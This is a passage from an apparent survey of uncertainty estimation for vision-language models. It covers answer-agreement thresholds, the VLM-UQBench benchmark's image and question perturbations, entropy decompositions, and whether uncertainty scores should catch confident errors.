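If the most common answer overall is wrong, its probability is β, which cannot exceed 1/L. So a most common answer with a probability above 1/L must be right. With L = 2, any probability above 50% guarantees this. With L = 1, all the wrong answers may be the same, so no level of agreement guarantees that the most common answer is right.

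Researchers need the right answers to compute L. If six of eight answers are "40", two are "45" and the right answer is "42", L is 1/0.75 = 1.33. On questions where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was also 1.33 for two of the three models and 1.50 for the third, corresponding to thresholds of 75% and 67%. But L was exactly 1 for 27% to 31% of these questions, so passing such a threshold does not guarantee that the answer to a new question is right.

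InternVL2-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL each answered 1,050 questions. When all eight answers to a question agreed, they were right 86% to 92% of the time, compared with 56% to 65% overall. Based on the reported counts, 5% to 12% of each model's mistakes occurred when all eight answers agreed, so no score based on agreement could have detected them.

Agreement had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, but the labels inflate this figure. Khanbayov and Kurban label a question "right" if more than half of the eight answers are right, so the rule almost guarantees a "wrong" label when the most common answer appears four times or fewer. Without these questions, the reported counts give an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77. Part of this drop is expected, because any score separates answers less well over a narrower range. The labelling rule also favours agreement in the comparison with mean token log-probability, which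 agreement won on two models and tied on the third.

That comparison also depended on the plotting software. In an earlier run, a fault made the program draw every chart with the same package, and log-probability did better on all three models. Switching packages caused more disagreement among the answers than any other change of style. Consistent answers are weak evidence if the changes between the images have little effect on the model anyway.

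Agreement among a model's answers can rise while its accuracy falls. Khanbayov and Kurban trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own majority answers, without ground-truth labels, and tested it on two chart types left out of training. In all five runs, agreement on these charts rose while accuracy fell by 8 to 19 percentage points. They used only one model and one training setup.

### Uncertainty without an error

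Uncertainty can also be high when the answer is right. In *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, Liu, Wang and He (2025) asked GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL to choose a true description of an image from four options, two of them true. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two true descriptions has an entropy of 0.69 and is always right. A model that splits it evenly between a true description and a false one has the same entropy but is wrong half the time.

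Because they know which options are true, they can separate the two cases:

total entropy = epistemic entropy + P(correct) × aleatoric entropy

Epistemic entropy treats the true options as a single answer, so it measures doubt between right and wrong answers. Aleatoric entropy measures the spread among the true options. In the first example, the epistemic part is zero, and in the second it is the full 0.69. Liu and colleagues argue that only the epistemic part reflects a model's confidence.

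They also found that using only one wording of a prompt can hide a model's uncertainty, especially when the model has little relevant knowledge. For GPT-4o, averaging the probabilities over ten rephrased prompts gave an AUROC of 0.78 on one dataset and 0.65 on another, compared with 0.72 and 0.60 when averaging over ten repetitions of the same prompt. Ta and colleagues leave the question unchanged because they found that rewording affected the answers more than image noise did. They regard this variation as a distraction, but the GPT-4o results suggest that some of it is useful.

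### Labels for uncertain images and questions

*VLM-UQBench* uses photographs and questions from blind people, taken from the VizWiz dataset. Online workers gave ten answers to each question. When the answers differed, five annotators marked the reasons, such as a poor image, an invalid question or an answer that isn't in the picture. The benchmark uses their votes to sort the examples into four sets.

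| Set | Votes of the five annotators | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | at most one for a poor image, and at most two for any problem with the question | 150 |
| Image | at least four for a poor image, and at most two for any problem with the question | 150 |
| Text | at most one for a poor image, and at least three for an invalid or subjective question | 150 |
| Cross-modal | all five for an ambiguous question, or all five for an answer that is not in the image | 122 |

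Three experts then removed unclear cases. In the cross-modal set, 113 items have an ambiguous question, such as one that could refer to several objects, and only nine lack the evidence.

Across nine models, semantic entropy separated the uncertain sets from the clean one with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89 for text, 0.67 to 0.87 for images and 0.66 to 0.81 for cross-modal items. Answer length explains part of the result for images. Cross-modal items were the hardest for eight of the nine models.

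A score trained on correctness labels did not detect every kind of uncertainty. *VLM-UQBench* tested the probe from *Grounded or Guessing?*, which predicts whether a model's answer will be right, after training it on questions about computer-generated scenes. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe reached 0.90 for images and 0.89 for text, but only 0.54 for cross-modal items. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was close to chance for all three.

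These labels describe what people found uncertain, which may differ from what is uncertain for a model. A model might read blurred text that the annotators could not, or interpret an ambiguous question the same way every time. A low uncertainty score would then be accurate, but the test would count it as a failure.

### Damaging the image or the question

*VLM-UQBench* adds test cases by altering clean items from VizWiz, the photograph dataset VQAv2 and the CLEVR scenes. It uses 15 kinds of change. Seven, such as blur, noise and pixelation, affect the image. Five, such as typos or a rewrite that asks for an opinion, affect the question. The other three affect how the question and image fit together, for example by blacking out the region the question is about.

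The first of the benchmark's two measures, the uncertainty reflection rate, is the share of items whose score rises after the change. Sampled answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers split the ten answers for each clean item in half and compared the two scores. The second half had the higher score in 45% to 48% of cases, depending on the model. The reflection rate exceeded this noise level in 117 of 168 combinations of model, dataset and kind of change for image changes, 61 of 120 for question changes, and 16 of 40 for cross-modal changes.

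The low cross-modal figure may be partly due to how the questions were changed. GPT-4o rewrote them to make them ambiguous, and nobody checked whether the new questions were ambiguous. When the researchers edited CLEVR questions so that several objects were certain to fit the description, the scores rose much more often than after an edit that preserved the answer.

The second measure, the hallucination consistency coefficient (HCC), tests whether the score rises more when the change causes an error. It uses only the CLEVR questions, whose right answers are known:

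HCC = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(n₁n₀ / n²)

M₁ is the average change in score for the n₁ items whose right answer became wrong, M₀ is the average for the other n₀ items, n is the total number of items, and s is the standard deviation of all the changes. HCC is the ordinary correlation between the change in an item's score and whether its right answer became wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 items become wrong, their scores rise by 0.5 on average, the other scores rise by 0.2 on average, and s is 0.8. HCC is then 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15, which is about the median in the actual results.

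HCC was significantly above zero in 693 of 1,902 settings and significantly below zero in 115. Each setting is a combination of one score, model, kind of change and question type. The count of 693 somewhat understates the link, because 597 settings had fewer than ten new errors, too few to detect a weak correlation. Among items that the model first answered correctly, the change in score separated new errors from answers that stayed right with a median AUROC of 0.60, a measure that does not depend on significance.

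The score on the changed picture, taken alone, did better, with a median of 0.69. This would be expected if some answers were already doubtful before the change. Suppose an item has a semantic entropy of 1.2 both before and after the picture is darkened, and the most probable answer changes from right to wrong. The change in score is zero, but a score of 1.2 would still have given a warning. For semantic entropy, the score on the changed picture had a median of 0.72, close to the 0.71 that Seifi and colleagues found on ordinary benchmarks. This score is also more practical, because a user normally sees only the damaged photograph.

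Some of the recorded errors may not be real errors. One of the image changes inverts the colours, so the original answer to a question about colour may no longer be right. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, 775 of 969 new errors involve answers that an output limit had cut short. Excluding these errors lowers the model's median AUROC for the change in score from 0.66 to 0.50. The researchers chose the strength of the image changes by eye and did not check their automatic scoring against human ratings.

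The benchmark also compares each kind of uncertain item only with clean ones, so doing well on it doesn't show that a score can tell a bad photograph from a bad question. A user would need that distinction to decide whether to retake the picture or rephrase the question.

### What a score has to detect

It is debatable whether an uncertainty score has failed when it is low for a confident error. On a narrow view, the score only has to detect errors that come from uncertainty. The model in the football example is nearly certain, and an entropy of 0.20 describes this correctly. Liu and colleagues come close to this view when they argue that the goal is to measure a model's lack of knowledge. So do Farquhar and colleagues, who designed semantic entropy to detect wrong answers that might have changed if the model had sampled again.

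On a broad view, an uncertainty score must predict errors of any kind, because users rely on it to decide which answers to trust. Park and colleagues define their task as estimating how likely an answer is to be hallucinated, and Ta and colleagues want a higher score to mean the answer is more likely to be incorrect. If a model wrongly answers "ball" with a low uncertainty score, the user is misled no matter why the model is certain.

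*VLM-UQBench* gives the narrow view some support. Semantic entropy was usually higher for uncertain photographs and questions, but changes in the scores were only weakly linked to new errors. The paper concludes that detecting uncertain inputs differs from tracking the errors they cause. A correctness test alone would therefore miss that semantic entropy detects uncertain inputs fairly well.

ViLP and the chart results support the broad view. Entropy did not help detect errors on ViLP's counterfactual images, and up to 14% of unanimous chart answers were wrong. Confident errors can be detected, however. On the counterfactual images with LLaVA-1.5-7B, the change after masking had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.48 for entropy. It seems reasonable to count the missed errors against entropy, since another score can find them with little extra computation.

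The narrow view is also hard to apply because someone has to decide which errors came from uncertainty. If the criterion is whether repeated answers disagree, semantic entropy passes by definition, because it measures that disagreement. The test needs a criterion that is independent of the score, and the human votes in VizWiz are only a rough substitute for one. The broad view is too permissive, because anything that predicts errors counts as a good score, including answer length or the name of the benchmark.

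For a warning shown to users, the broad view is more convincing, because a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not the model was certain. The narrow view suits researchers who claim only to measure uncertainty, but a good result by that standard does not show that the score detects hallucinations in general. Researchers can serve both purposes by reporting results for ordinary and counterfactual images separately, as Park and colleagues did for ViLP. A single AUROC for entropy on the mixed set would depend heavily on the share of counterfactual images.
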